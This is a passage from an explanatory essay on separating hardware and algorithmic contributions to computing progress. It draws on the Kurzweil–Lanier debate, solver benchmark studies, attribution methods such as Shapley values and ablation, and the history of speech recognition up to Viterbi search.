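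The later product must have worked differently, probably by starting with models trained on many other speakers and adjusting them to the new user's voice. Makhoul and Schwartz describe a method that needs only about two minutes of speech from the new user, who reads sentences that earlier speakers have also recorded. The system then derives a simple transformation that turns the earlier speakers' models into models of the new voice. In a pilot experiment, a recogniser trained on native speakers of American English made eight times as many errors with four non-native speakers as with native speakers. Two minutes of adaptation cut the non-native speakers' errors by a factor of five.

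On a computer from 2001, the 1985 program would respond faster, but the user would still have to pause between words and spend three hours training it. With enough memory, its vocabulary could be extended to 100,000 words, but at 11 seconds per word the training would take 300 hours. Faster machines running 1985 methods would therefore not have produced the 2001 package. Some of the credit belongs to new methods and some to the recordings of other speakers that those methods needed. According to Makhoul and Schwartz's figures, better search algorithms had also contributed about as much to recognition speed by the early 1990s as faster workstations had.

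Continuous dictation also arrived sooner than people expected. According to Garfinkel's 1998 magazine feature *Enter the Dragon*, pundits were still saying in the autumn of 1995 that desktop machines would not transcribe continuous speech until at least 2000. Dragon released its product in 1997. Moore's law was well known by then, so the surprise may have come from better algorithms. This is weak evidence, because the pundits may not have calculated how much computing the task would need.

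This defence upholds Kurzweil's claim that the software had improved, but it also supports Lanier's argument. Lanier had written that he saw no evidence that Moore's law could outrun the problems of software without "additional unforeseen intellectual achievements". If speech recognition needed new methods as well as new chips, it depended on such achievements. Its progress doesn't guarantee that the next ones will arrive on time, and Kurzweil's forecast requires them to.

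### Kurzweil's own growth rates

Kurzweil also answered the claim about productivity directly. He estimated that software productivity doubled about every six years, while the price-performance of processors was doubling about every year. Over the 16 years from 1985 to 2001, these rates give

hardware: 2¹⁶ ≈ 65,000

software productivity: 2^(16/6) ≈ 6

Hardware therefore improved about 10,000 times as much as software productivity. This figure probably exaggerates the gap, because it applies Kurzweil's one-year doubling time for 2001 to the whole period. Lanier's doubling time of about a year and a half gives a hardware gain of roughly 1,600 times, which is still more than 250 times the gain in productivity. At either rate, Kurzweil's estimate supports Lanier's statement that core techniques had not kept up with hardware.

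Kurzweil answered that software productivity was "nonetheless growing exponentially". Doubling every six years means growth of about 12% a year, which would be excellent in most industries. But any steady percentage growth is exponential, and the dispute was about whether software kept pace.

Kurzweil based his estimate that productivity doubles every six years on experience rather than measurement. He wrote that his teams of three or four people could do in a few months what, 25 years earlier, would have taken a dozen or more people a year or more. If that means four people working for three months instead of a dozen working for a year, the work fell from 144 person-months to 12, a twelvefold gain in productivity. Doubling every six years for 25 years would give a factor of 18. These factors are close enough to suggest that the anecdote and the estimate come from the same impression. One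 inventor's teams are a small sample, and their tasks may have changed along with their tools.

The package comparison also gives a growth rate, but the result depends on which rows you use. The price fell by a factor of 100, while words of vocabulary per dollar rose from 0.2 to 2,000, a factor of 10,000. The larger figure exceeds the hardware gain if hardware doubled at Lanier's rate, but falls well short of it if hardware doubled at Kurzweil's. In *The Singularity Is Near* Kurzweil says that software prices were falling even faster than hardware prices. His table supports this only if one gives great weight to improvements in quality, and there is no agreed way to convert an improvement such as no longer having to pause between words into doublings of price-performance.

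### Whether speech recognition is typical

Kurzweil wrote that comparisons of software price-performance were dramatic in "virtually every area", but he gave figures only for speech recognition. Lanier complained that programs are brittle because they have to be perfect "in a universe that prefers statistics", but a recogniser based on hidden Markov models is itself statistical. An odd pronunciation lowers a word's score but doesn't crash the program. Kurzweil himself wrote that in pattern recognition, his own field, methods such as Markov models and neural networks avoided the brittleness of explicitly programmed logic. This makes speech recognition an unusual kind of software, and success with such methods is weak evidence about operating systems or payroll programs.

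Kurzweil's other examples were more relevant to Lanier's complaint. Software that lands aircraft or monitors patients in critical care is complex and rarely fails, so complex software doesn't have to be brittle. But these examples don't show how much labour such software takes or whether writing it has become easier.

Kurzweil and Lanier disagreed less about slow user interfaces than it seemed. Kurzweil invited Lanier to try doing modern work on a 15-year-old computer. He attributed the delays to users, who kept demanding more sophisticated functions. If they stopped, he argued, faster hardware would soon remove the delays. He therefore agreed that software used up much of the gain from faster hardware, but he thought users got something worthwhile in return.

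### The dispute in 2010 and 2011

In a post on Econlib (2010), a blogger used the speech example against Kurzweil, quoting Robert Fortner's claim that the accuracy of speech recognition "flat-lined in 2001" before reaching human levels. The blogger added that raw computer power was not enough to solve complex problems, and that Kurzweil's predictions tended to be over-optimistic. The plateau was not permanent, since neural networks brought large new gains within a few years. But if Fortner was right that accuracy had stalled while processors kept improving, that is evidence against explaining progress by hardware alone. It also shows how risky it is to extend a trend from three products.

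In October 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves renewed the argument about software in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an article in Technology Review. AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI, outlines their reasoning in *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*. They argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. In their view, to get that software people must understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. They thought people were unlikely to understand the brain in detail by 2045, the date Kurzweil had given for the Singularity.

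They called their main reason the "complexity brake". In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they say that the closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find, so understanding it gets harder as they learn more. Progress in software would then slow even if chips continued to improve exponentially.

Speech recognition is a partial counterexample to the brake. Developers built useful recognisers without a detailed account of how the brain understands speech, because training algorithms could estimate the models from recordings. Knowledge of hearing did help with some details, such as the frequency scale on which recognisers measure sound. The example also fits poorly with Kurzweil's 2001 proposal to get the software of intelligence by reverse engineering the brain. He cited Lloyd Watts's models of the brain's hearing regions, which helped a recogniser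 follow one speaker against background noise, but the commercial recognisers in his table had improved mainly by other methods.

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, complained that Allen had ignored the arguments in *The Singularity Is Near*. He said he had written the book to answer earlier criticisms, including the claim that "software is stuck in the mud". He also cited a 2010 report to the US president by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The council wrote that in many areas better algorithms had increased performance far more than faster processors had. Its main example was a measured speed-up in linear programming, a method for planning and scheduling.

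This was a stronger argument than the price of a dictation package, because it separated the algorithm's contribution from the machine's. It also went beyond what Kurzweil had claimed in 2001, when he put the growth of software productivity well below that of hardware. Both claims can be true, since programmers may find much faster algorithms without writing programs much faster. But the council's figure came from a field other than speech recognition. The council listed speech recognition among the areas where algorithms had "evolved remarkably" in the previous decade, but gave no number. It explained that the improvement was hard to quantify because it was as much in quality as in running time.

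## How to separate the causes of a performance gain

The linear programming example that Kurzweil cited from the 2010 report to the US president separates the gain from hardware from the gain from algorithms. *big problems with big iron* (2011), a post on a blog about the theory of computing, repeats the figures. A production planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, a speed-up of about 43 million. Faster processors account for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for the remaining factor of about 43,000. The post adds that a speed-up is always the product of a hardware factor and an algorithm factor.

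Credit for a performance gain is hard to divide between algorithms and hardware, because a new algorithm may help much more on one machine than on another. Researchers have four main ways of dividing it. They can run old and new algorithms on both old and new machines, or remove improvements from a modern system one at a time. They can also track how much computing it takes to reach a fixed level of performance, or fit a statistical model to many systems and credit algorithms with whatever the model leaves unexplained.

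### Swapping algorithms and machines

In a swap experiment, a researcher runs the old and new algorithms on each of the old and new machines, with the same problem each time. Here are four invented running times, in seconds.

| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old algorithm | 1,000 | 100 |
| New algorithm | 250 | 5 |

Together, the new machine and the new algorithm cut the time from 1,000 seconds to 5, a factor of 200. If the machine changes first, it cuts the time to 100 seconds, a factor of 10, and the algorithm then cuts it to 5, a factor of 20. If the algorithm changes first, it cuts the time to 250 seconds, a factor of 4, and the machine then cuts it to 5, a factor of 50. Depending on the order, a writer can therefore correctly report either that the algorithm contributed twice as much as hardware or that hardware contributed 12.5 times as much as the algorithm.

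Compared with the starting point, the new machine alone makes the program 10 times faster, and the new algorithm alone makes it 4 times faster. If these gains simply multiplied, the two together would make it 40 times faster and cut the time to 25 seconds, but the actual time is 5 seconds. The remaining factor of 5 is the interaction, the part of the gain that appears only when both things change. It might arise because the new algorithm uses a large table that fits in the new machine's memory but not the old one's, so on the old machine the program keeps rereading it from disk. Interactions can also reduce a gain. If the new algorithm and the new machine both remove the same delay, the combined speed-up is smaller than the product of the separate ones.

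The Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, is a rule for dividing a joint gain. It considers every order in which the causes could have arrived and averages what each one adds. Speed-ups multiply, so the averaging has to be done on a logarithmic scale. With two causes, that means multiplying each cause's two factors and taking the square root:

hardware: √(10 × 50) ≈ 22

algorithm: √(20 × 4) ≈ 9

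Before rounding, these multiply to exactly 200. The calculation gives each cause its separate factor and an equal share of the interaction, √5 or about 2.2. Sharing the interaction equally is a convention that no experiment could show to be right or wrong. Another reasonable method is to credit the causes in the order they actually occurred. If the new machine was on sale for years before anyone thought of the algorithm, the hardware brought a tenfold gain and the algorithm a further twentyfold gain.

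For forecasting, the interaction between hardware and algorithm may be more useful than the split of the gain between them. The new machine sped up the old algorithm by a factor of 10 and the new algorithm by a factor of 50, so a forecast of the effect of better chips based on the old algorithm would have been far too low.

A swap experiment needs programs that run on both machines, and problems that the old program can solve on the old machine but that aren't trivial for the new program on the new one. Because the experiment swaps whole programs, the "algorithm" factor includes code optimisation unless someone writes the old and new algorithms with equal care.

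### Twenty years of satisfiability solvers

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran a full swap experiment on the satisfiability problem (SAT). A SAT solver looks for a way to set the variables in a logical formula to true or false so that the whole formula is true. The researchers tested three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019, both on a computer from 1999 and on one from 2019. A solver had 15 minutes for each of the 200 problems. The table gives the average number solved.

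| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers | 94 | 191 |

Fichte and colleagues compared new solvers on an old computer with old solvers on a new one. The new solvers won narrowly, by 94 problems to 80. If a problem counts as solved when any of a group's three solvers solved it, the two groups tied at 124.

The other two cells show how much the causes depended on each other. Changing the computer first adds 27 problems, and then changing the solvers adds 111. In the opposite order, the solvers add 41 and the computer adds 97. Averaging the two orders gives 76 problems to the solvers and 62 to the hardware. About half of the total gain, 70 of 138 problems, comes from the interaction between the two. The true interaction may be larger, since the new solvers on the new computer had few problems left to solve.

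The gains also varied widely between programs, which the averages don't show. Grasp, from 1996, solved 73 problems on the old computer and 76 on the new one, so 20 years of hardware progress barely helped it. Siege, from 2003, went from 37 to 93. MapleSat19, which won a major competition in 2019, solved 195 problems on the new computer but only 77 on the old one. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation, but they suspected, among other things, that its developers had tuned it heavily for modern hardware. If so, part of the gain attributed to algorithms in the experiment came from code optimisation.

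The source code of siege seems to be lost, and another well-known solver survived only as a program that would not run on a modern operating system. Fichte and colleagues had to edit some of the old code before modern compilers would accept it. They also used modern operating systems on both computers, so the experiment could not measure how much improvements in compilers and operating systems had contributed. Many recent test problems were too large for the 1999 computer, which ruled out the kind of problem where the benefits of new solvers and new machines might have reinforced each other most.

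### Linear programming, from one problem to hundreds

Linear programming finds the best plan when the goal and all the limits are weighted sums, for example how much of each product a factory should make with the materials it has. In mixed-integer programming, some of the quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of lorries to send, which usually makes the problem much harder. Bixby's *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* dates modern linear programming to George Dantzig's work in 1947.

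The 43-million-fold example comes from Martin Grötschel, a German expert in optimisation. A presentation by Gurobi (2017), a company that sells solvers, appears to describe the same problem, which has 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. The 1997 version of CPLEX, a commercial solver, took 1.5 hours, a 480-fold speed-up according to the presentation. The 2003 version took 59.1 seconds, a 43,500-fold speed-up. These speed-ups imply that the original solver needed about 30 days on the same machine, which would be 82 years on a machine 1,000 times slower. Nobody can have timed an 82-year run, so the 82 years was probably calculated this way.

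That makes it a swap experiment with half the cells missing, because the programs ran only on a recent machine and a general estimate of processor speed stands in for the old one. In the invented example above, comparing the algorithms on the newer machine gives the algorithm a factor of 20 instead of 4. An ordinary computer of 1988 probably couldn't have held the problem in memory either. In a 1999 study, the largest linear program that fit on a PC with 512 megabytes of memory had about 1.7 million variables, not many more than this one.

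Even a better measurement would cover only this one problem. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, object that the presidential council drew its conclusion about algorithms in "many areas" from linear solvers alone. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, thinks Grötschel's example was very likely chosen because it shows a large speed-up. Broader tests support her suspicion. On 677 linear programs, solvers became on average only 2.3 times faster between 1997 and 2001, while solving the production planning problem became about 90 times faster between 1997 and 2003. Bixby estimated that machines and algorithms each contributed a factor of about 1,000 between 1987 and 2001. By that estimate algorithms improved rapidly, but no more than machines, whereas in Grötschel's example the factor for algorithms is 43 times the factor for machines.

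Much of this evidence comes from people who sell solvers. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) points out that Gurobi's chief executive designed and analysed the benchmark behind a 21-year record of solver progress, and that he had an incentive to show large gains. It also notes that the benchmark cut off long searches, which understated the gains by making the older solvers look better than they were.

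In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) compared several vendors' programs, using the fastest one available in each period for each problem. One author works for a vendor, but they are unusually frank about how such results can mislead. To measure the speedup from hardware, they ran one old program on 33 linear programs, using a Pentium III and a recent Intel processor. The newer machine was 21 times faster on average, ranging from 16 to nearly 47 times. They then compared old and new programs on the newer machine.

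| | Hardware | Programs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | 20 | 9 | 180 |
| Mixed-integer programs | 20 | 50 | 1,000 |

The fourth cell is missing here too, because the new programs would not run on the old 32-bit computer. Koch and colleagues therefore had to count hardware first, which credited the whole interaction to the programs. The interaction may be large, because the new programs could spread work over eight processor cores and most of the old ones could not. The "programs" column therefore includes gains that needed both new code and new chips. The hardware column covers only ordinary processors. In 2020 none of the leading solvers used graphics processors, although a more recent survey, *An overview of mathematical programming solvers*, lists them among the newer techniques.

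The factor of 50 covers only the problems that the old programs could solve within a day. Even on the modern machine, they could not solve 149 of the 240 problems in a standard 2017 collection. The new programs solved these 149 in an average of 104 seconds. No single speed-up can fairly include these problems, because the result depends on how long the old programs are allowed to run. With a limit of one hour, Koch and colleagues calculated an overall factor of 37. With a limit of 24 hours it was 335, and also counting each failure as 100 times the limit raised it to 8,125.

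A machine 12 times faster would have brought only 14 of these problems under two hours, because just 14 took the old programs between two and 24 hours. Koch and colleagues conclude that when an unsolvable problem becomes solvable, better algorithms are almost always the reason, and that faster hardware mainly reduces the time needed for problems that were already solvable.

These experiments separate hardware from software better than they separate algorithms from code. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) attributes the speed-up of commercial solvers from 1990 to 2019 to mathematical and implementation improvements together. For linear programs, Koch and colleagues found little theoretical progress after 2001. The ninefold gain came largely from better preparation of the problems, faster matrix arithmetic routines and the use of several cores. A good part of that gain counts as code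 optimisation as defined here.

### Removing one improvement at a time

An ablation study starts with a complete modern system. The researcher removes one component or replaces it with an older equivalent, measures how much worse the system gets, then restores the original and goes on to the next component. Ablation studies are so common in machine learning because they don't require old machines or lost source code.

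Its weakness is that a component's value depends on the rest of the program. Fichte and colleagues also tested solvers by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who wrote several generations of SAT algorithms in a uniform style without hardware tricks. One optional component simplifies the formula before the search begins. The table shows how many problems each solver solved with and without this component.

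| Search method and computer | Without simplification | With simplification |
|---|---|---|
| Older method, 1999 computer | 6 | 4 |
| Older method, 2019 computer | 4 | 45 |
| Newer method, 1999 computer | 31 | 31 |
| Newer method, 2019 computer | 98 | 104 |

An ablation of the most modern version would show that simplification adds 6 solved problems, but simplification added 41 when the old search method ran on the new computer. The newer method records the cause of each dead end so that it doesn't repeat the mistake, and this may provide much of the benefit that the older method gets from simplification.

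Ablation underestimates the effect of components that can substitute for each other. Suppose a program takes 10 seconds with two improvements, 12 seconds with either one alone, and 100 seconds with neither. Removing one at a time suggests that each makes the program 1.2 times faster, although together they make it 10 times faster. If the components need each other, ablation overestimates their effects. For example, if the program takes 100 seconds unless both improvements are present, each appears to account for the full tenfold speedup. Koch and colleagues report both patterns in mixed-integer solvers and say there is no easy and meaningful way to divide the progress among features.

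Tuning makes it harder to measure what each part of a modern system contributes. Developers choose the settings with all the parts in place, so removing one leaves the others badly adjusted. For a fair ablation, they have to retune the remaining parts after each removal, which can take as much work as building the system again.

### Holding performance fixed

A researcher can also hold performance fixed and measure how much computing is needed to reach it. Suppose the target is a word error rate of 10%. For each year, the researcher finds the system that reaches the target with the fewest arithmetic operations. If that takes 1,000 units of computing in one year and 50 units five years later, the computing needed has fallen by a factor of 20. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* applies this method to image recognition. Because the method counts operations instead of seconds,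 the result doesn't depend on the speed of the machine, and the researcher doesn't need a working computer from the earlier year.

A related measure, the compute-equivalent gain, is the factor by which the old method's computing would have to grow to match the new method's improvement. If a new method lowers the error rate from 12% to 10%, and the old method could reach 10% only with eight times the computing, the gain is 8. But if the old method levels off at 11%, no increase in computing is large enough to match the new one.

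Koch and colleagues describe a case like this. In January 2008, researchers published a linear program with 29 million variables that no existing software could solve. The first successful run, completed in 2009, took 139 days. Later software on a larger machine took 16.5 hours, a 200-fold speed-up over about ten years. Koch and colleagues could only call the first year's progress "infinite", because there was no earlier solution time to compare with.

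This approach assumes that the number of operations is a fair measure of the computing resources used, so it would miss the time FlashAttention saves by moving less data. It also assumes that the training data stayed the same. The result depends on the target too, since a technique that saves a lot of computing at a 10% error rate may save very little at 3%. The measurement can start only once some system has reached the target, so it leaves out all the work that made the target reachable.

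### Crediting algorithms with the remainder

The statistical approach uses many systems that nobody designed to be compared. The researcher records each one's error rate, the computing and data that went into it, and its date, then fits an equation such as

log E = a − b log C − c log D − gt

Here E is the error rate, C the amount of computing, D the amount of training data and t the year. The coefficients b and c measure how much the error falls as computing and data grow. Researchers call the last term, gt, algorithmic progress. It is the improvement over time that neither computing nor data explains. Economists measure technical progress in much the same way, as the growth in output that extra labour and capital don't explain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) applies this approach to the models behind chatbots.

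The result is sensitive to b. Suppose, leaving data aside, that over five years the error rate halves while computing grows 16-fold, or four doublings. If each doubling cuts errors by 10%, four doublings leave 66% of the errors, and something else must account for the drop to 50%, an effect equal to a further sixfold increase in computing. If each doubling cuts errors by 15%, four doublings leave 52%, and the remaining drop is equal to only a 1.2-fold increase. The two rates may be hard to tell apart, because newer systems nearly always use more computing as well as newer methods.

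The remainder also includes the effects of everything the equation omits, such as cleaner data, bug fixes, more patient tuning and any tendency of developers to adjust their systems to a familiar test. The equation also assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of computing at every scale. If some methods help only large models, the analysis has the same interaction problem as the swap experiment but lacks the separate cells that would reveal it.

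### Chess and the other domains in Grace's survey

Grace, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, often used a simpler form of this subtraction. She subtracted a rough estimate of hardware's contribution from the total progress in a field.

Chess programs gained about 50 points a year over four decades on the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means an expected score of about 76%. Working out how much of this came from hardware requires knowing how many points a faster machine adds. One historical estimate was that a sixfold increase in speed let a program look one level further ahead, and that each level added about 200 points. This held for weaker programs, but the benefit shrank as programs improved. If each level had added the full 200 points from 1978 to 1989, hardware alone would explain the whole gain in those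 years, which Grace finds implausible. On equal hardware, Rybka 1.1, the best engine of 2006, was about 200 points weaker than a later version, so software certainly improved between the two versions.

Hardware and software gains are easily confused when both change at once, as they did on a Swedish chess rating list in 2008. The organisers switched to computers with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system. At about the same time, a much stronger engine, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. The top rating jumped, but the list alone could not separate the effect of the hardware from that of the engine. Top ratings on other lists, which had kept their hardware, also jumped when the new engine arrived, but by about 120 points less. The average program on the Swedish list had also gained 120 points, so 120 points is a reasonable estimate of the hardware's effect.

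The effect of processor speed alone is still hard to estimate. Grace reports a figure from chess forums of 60 points per doubling, but after allowing for the extra cores and the new operating system, she could attribute only 0 to 30 points of the Swedish change to doubled speed. If speed doubles every two years, hardware accounts for 30 of the 50 points gained each year at 60 points per doubling, or 15 at 30 points per doubling. Grace concludes that the estimates are very noisy but consistent with hardware accounting for about half of the gain.

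Across Grace's six areas, which also include Go, factoring large numbers and physics simulations, gains from algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. She warns that people tend to report on fields where progress has been fast. In SAT competitions on fixed hardware, solvers improved by 5% to 15% a year. But in a list that a SAT researcher compiled to illustrate progress, the time to solve one problem fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.01 seconds in 2001. The competition results are better evidence, because nobody chose the problems after seeing how much they had improved.

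For speech recognition, Grace does not divide the progress between causes. She reproduces a history of error rates from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and cites two studies of broadcast news in which multiplying the training data by a given factor lowered the error rate by about the same number of percentage points each time. The speech researcher Roger Moore extrapolated such trends and estimated that reaching zero errors would take between 600,000 and 10 million hours of recordings. That extrapolation goes too far beyond the data to be trusted, but the studies do show that more data alone can lower the error rate, and a split between hardware and algorithms leaves out this cause. Moore also thought that error rates for conversation were levelling off at between 20% and 50%. AI Impacts notes that nobody has updated Grace's findings since 2013, and that machine learning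 progressed faster afterwards.

### Counting steps in 113 families of algorithms

Sherry and Thompson avoided hand-picked examples by going through 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. They grouped algorithms into 113 families, each solving one problem, such as sorting a list. Within each family, they recorded every discovery that reduced the worst-case number of steps, and compared the rate of improvement with that of processors between 1978 and 2017.

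The gain from a better algorithm depends on n, the size of the input. Searching n records one by one takes up to n steps, while a method that halves the remaining candidates each time takes about log₂ n. The improvement is about 15-fold (100/6.6) for 100 records and nearly 4 million-fold for 100 million. Sherry and Thompson's results for the whole collection show the same dependence on size.

| Input size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
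|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

Just under half of the algorithm families barely improved at any problem size, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, so we can infer very little about the others from a single family such as linear programming. The council's statement about "many areas" is defensible, but the same statement about the typical algorithm would be wrong, because most families improved more slowly than hardware even at a billion items.

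These step counts ignore constant factors, and some methods with excellent step counts have constants so large that no one uses them. Sherry and Thompson checked the 65% of families where they could reconstruct the full count, and found that including the constants made almost no difference on average. Relying on worst cases is a more serious problem, because it can rank methods in the wrong order. The ellipsoid method for linear programming is guaranteed not to have a running time that grows exponentially, while the simplex method in common use has no such guarantee. Yet according to *The Mathematics of László Lovász*, no program based on the ellipsoid method has performed satisfactorily, while versions of the simplex method have produced astonishing results.

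The survey also covers only problems with an exact, provable answer. Speech recognition isn't one of them, because a recogniser can only estimate from the sound what the speaker said. The part of a recogniser most like Sherry and Thompson's algorithm families is the search for the most probable word sequence, and even there, practical systems return a good sequence that may not be the most probable.

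### An experiment for speech recognition

Grace suggests running historical algorithms on modern machines, which would let researchers identify the contributions of hardware and software. For speech recognition, the experiment would have to vary at least four factors. The settings below are one possible choice for 2000 to 2026.

| | Old setting | New setting |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Recogniser based on hidden Markov models, as published around 2000 | End-to-end neural network |
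| Code | Plain program, written for clarity | Same method, tuned for the machine it runs on |
| Machine | Desktop PC from 2000 | Server with current graphics processors |
| Training set | 100 hours of transcribed speech | 100,000 hours |

Two settings for each of four causes make 16 combinations. The causes could have arrived in 24 orders, and each cause's Shapley value is its average contribution across those orders. Adding a third setting for each cause, from 1985, to test Kurzweil's original comparison would raise the number of combinations to 81.

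All the systems would transcribe the same test recordings. The recordings should be new, so that no developer could have trained or tuned a system on them, and should include conversation and speech in noisy rooms as well as reading aloud. The same scoring rule would have to apply to every transcript, because otherwise a difference in format, such as "7" instead of "seven", could be mistaken for a difference in accuracy.

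The experiment also needs a time limit. A slow computer running the same program on the same data eventually produces the same words as a fast one, so without a limit, hardware would appear to contribute nothing to accuracy. Each combination might get 30 days for training and have to transcribe with a real-time factor below 1. The researchers would use the largest model the machine and code could handle within those limits. A PC from 2000 could process only a small fraction of 100,000 hours of audio in 30 days, but its poor error rate would still be a valid result.

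The researchers would need to tune each combination separately, with equal effort for old and new methods. Otherwise the experiment would favour whichever method they knew best. They would also have to write both versions of the code themselves, since few commercial recognisers of the period are likely to survive in modifiable form. A log of the programmers' hours would provide some evidence on software productivity.

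The researchers should report both the word error rate within the time limit and the computing time needed to reach a fixed error rate. They should compare error rates on a logarithmic scale, so that a fall from 20% to 10% counts as much as one from 10% to 5%. The split of credit between algorithms and engineering could differ between the two results. For example, tuned code might do little for accuracy but account for most of the fall in computing time.

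If the old method nearly matched the neural network's accuracy once it had the new machine, tuned code and 100,000 hours of speech, most of the gain would be due to hardware and data. If the neural network were much more accurate with only 100 hours, more of the gain would be due to the method. If it were more accurate only with the large training set, much of the gain would come from an interaction between method and data. Researchers have already made a few of these comparisons by training neural and older acoustic models on the same recordings.

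## Speech recognition before deep learning: models, search and faster machines

Nobody seems to have run a full swap experiment on speech recognisers from before deep learning. The closest substitute is a set of 1994 estimates by Makhoul and Schwartz, which give separate figures for the gains from better search, faster workstations and better models. Their figures overlap with the first half of the period in Kurzweil's package comparison. The methods behind these gains grew out of a 1970s US military programme.

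### Hearsay, Dragon and Harpy

In 1971 a study group under the computer scientist Allen Newell proposed a five-year programme, which the US military's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded. By 1976 a system had to accept connected speech from many cooperative speakers, with a 1,000-word vocabulary and a restricted grammar, and misinterpret fewer than 10% of sentences. It could use about 300 million computer instructions per second of speech. This limit helps separate the credit due to better methods from the credit due to faster machines, because it measures how much computing a method needs, regardless of the machine's speed.

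*Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, by Reddy, describes a series of systems built by the group he led at Carnegie Mellon University. The first, Hearsay-I (1972), had separate modules for sounds, grammar and meaning, which proposed and rejected guesses on a shared "blackboard". When the system was recognising spoken chess moves, one module used the position of the pieces to rule out guesses that made no sense. Averaged over several tasks, Hearsay-I got 69% of sentences wrong and needed 3 to 15 million instructions per second of speech.

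James Baker's Dragon (1974) instead put knowledge of sounds, words and grammar into a single network, treated speech as a hidden Markov process, and searched every path through the network for the most probable one. Its sentence error rate was lower, at 51%, but it needed 14 to 50 million instructions.

Harpy, which Bruce Lowerre completed in 1976, kept Dragon's single network but searched only the promising parts. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues) reproduces the programme's final results. A semantic error is a misinterpreted request, so a wrong word that doesn't change the meaning isn't counted. The branching factor is the average number of words the grammar allows next.

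| System | Semantic error | Million instructions per second of speech | Branching factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 5% | 28 | 33 |
| Hearsay-II | 9% | 85 | 33 |
| SDC | 76% | 92 | 105 |
| HWIM | 56% | 500 | 196 |

Harpy was the only system that clearly met the targets, and it used less than a tenth of the computing allowed. Comparing it with SDC and HWIM, which came from other laboratories, is unfair to them because their grammars left more words to choose from. Harpy and Hearsay-II ran on the same task, so comparing them is more informative.

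Harpy's developers compiled the grammar, the pronunciation of each word and the rules for how sounds change between words into a network of 15,000 nodes. This took 13 hours on a PDP-10 computer, but they had to do it only once per task. Each path through the network represented the sounds of one permitted sentence, and the recogniser looked for the path that best matched the recording.

Erman and colleagues, who built the losing system, think Harpy was more accurate for three main reasons. Its network took so little computation to search that it could keep doubtful partial sentences for longer, so it discarded the right one less often. It had better rules for the sounds where words meet. Its developers had also debugged and tuned it far more thoroughly, partly because the efficient search reduced the computation needed for each test run.

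### From hand-written rules to trained probabilities

Harpy's network looked like Dragon's, but Reddy notes that it left out the transition probabilities. People had written its pronunciations and word-boundary rules by hand. The statistical approach prevailed later. The mathematician Leonard Baum and his colleagues developed the theory of hidden Markov models in the late 1960s, but for a decade only a handful of organisations used it for speech. According to Makhoul and Schwartz, a workshop in 1980 persuaded a few more to try it. DARPA started a new programme in 1984, and experiments soon showed that hidden Markov models outperformed the alternatives. Spicer (2021) recounts in *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More* that Sphinx, the speaker-independent system of 1987, combined Dragon's models with Harpy's search.

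Linguists had a serious objection to using Markov models for language. In such a model the next step depends only on the current state, and no natural language works like that. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* answers that the model is an approximation, not a claim about language itself. If something earlier in the sentence matters, the designer can add states that record it. For instance, the designer can make the probability of a word depend on the previous word by giving the model a different state for each possible previous word. Adding states improves the approximation but requires more computing and training data.

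By 2001 the field had largely accepted relying on statistical models and computing power over expert knowledge. In *Current State of the Art in Large Vocabulary Automatic Speech Recognition Algorithms*, Padmanabhan and Picheny (2001) of IBM wrote that expert knowledge of how people produce and hear speech had proved inadequate for continuous speech. Models with hundreds of thousands of adjustable parameters, trained on hundreds of hours of recordings, had done better. They credited the improvement to these statistical techniques and a massive increase in computing power. They added that computing speed had "more than kept pace" with researchers' ability to add parameters intelligently. If so, researchers in those years were short of good ideas about what to add, and faster chips alone would not have helped much.

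### How Viterbi search, beam search and N-best lists work

These models would be unusable if a recognizer had to check every path through them. The Viterbi algorithm is guaranteed to find the most probable path without doing so. At each frame, it keeps only the most probable path into each state and discards the rest. This is safe because, in a Markov model, what happens next depends only on the current state. Two paths that reach the same state at the same frame have the same possible continuations, so the less probable one can never become the more probable.

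The table applies the procedure to the three-state model from the first section, with its four frames A, B, B, C. Each cell gives the probability of the best route ending in that state at that frame.

| State | Frame 1 (A) | Frame 2 (B) | Frame 3 (B) | Frame 4 (C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.056 | 0.0045 | 0.0002 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.112 | 0.0056 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.021 | 0.042 | 0.0336 |

A route can reach state 3 at frame 4 from state 2, which gives 0.112 × 0.5 = 0.056, by staying in state 3, which gives 0.042 × 0.6 = 0.025, or from state 1, which gives less than 0.001. The algorithm keeps the largest value, 0.056, and multiplies it by 0.6, the probability that state 3 produces template C. Multiplying by 0.4, the probability of leaving the phoneme, gives 0.0134, the same as for the best of the six complete routes.

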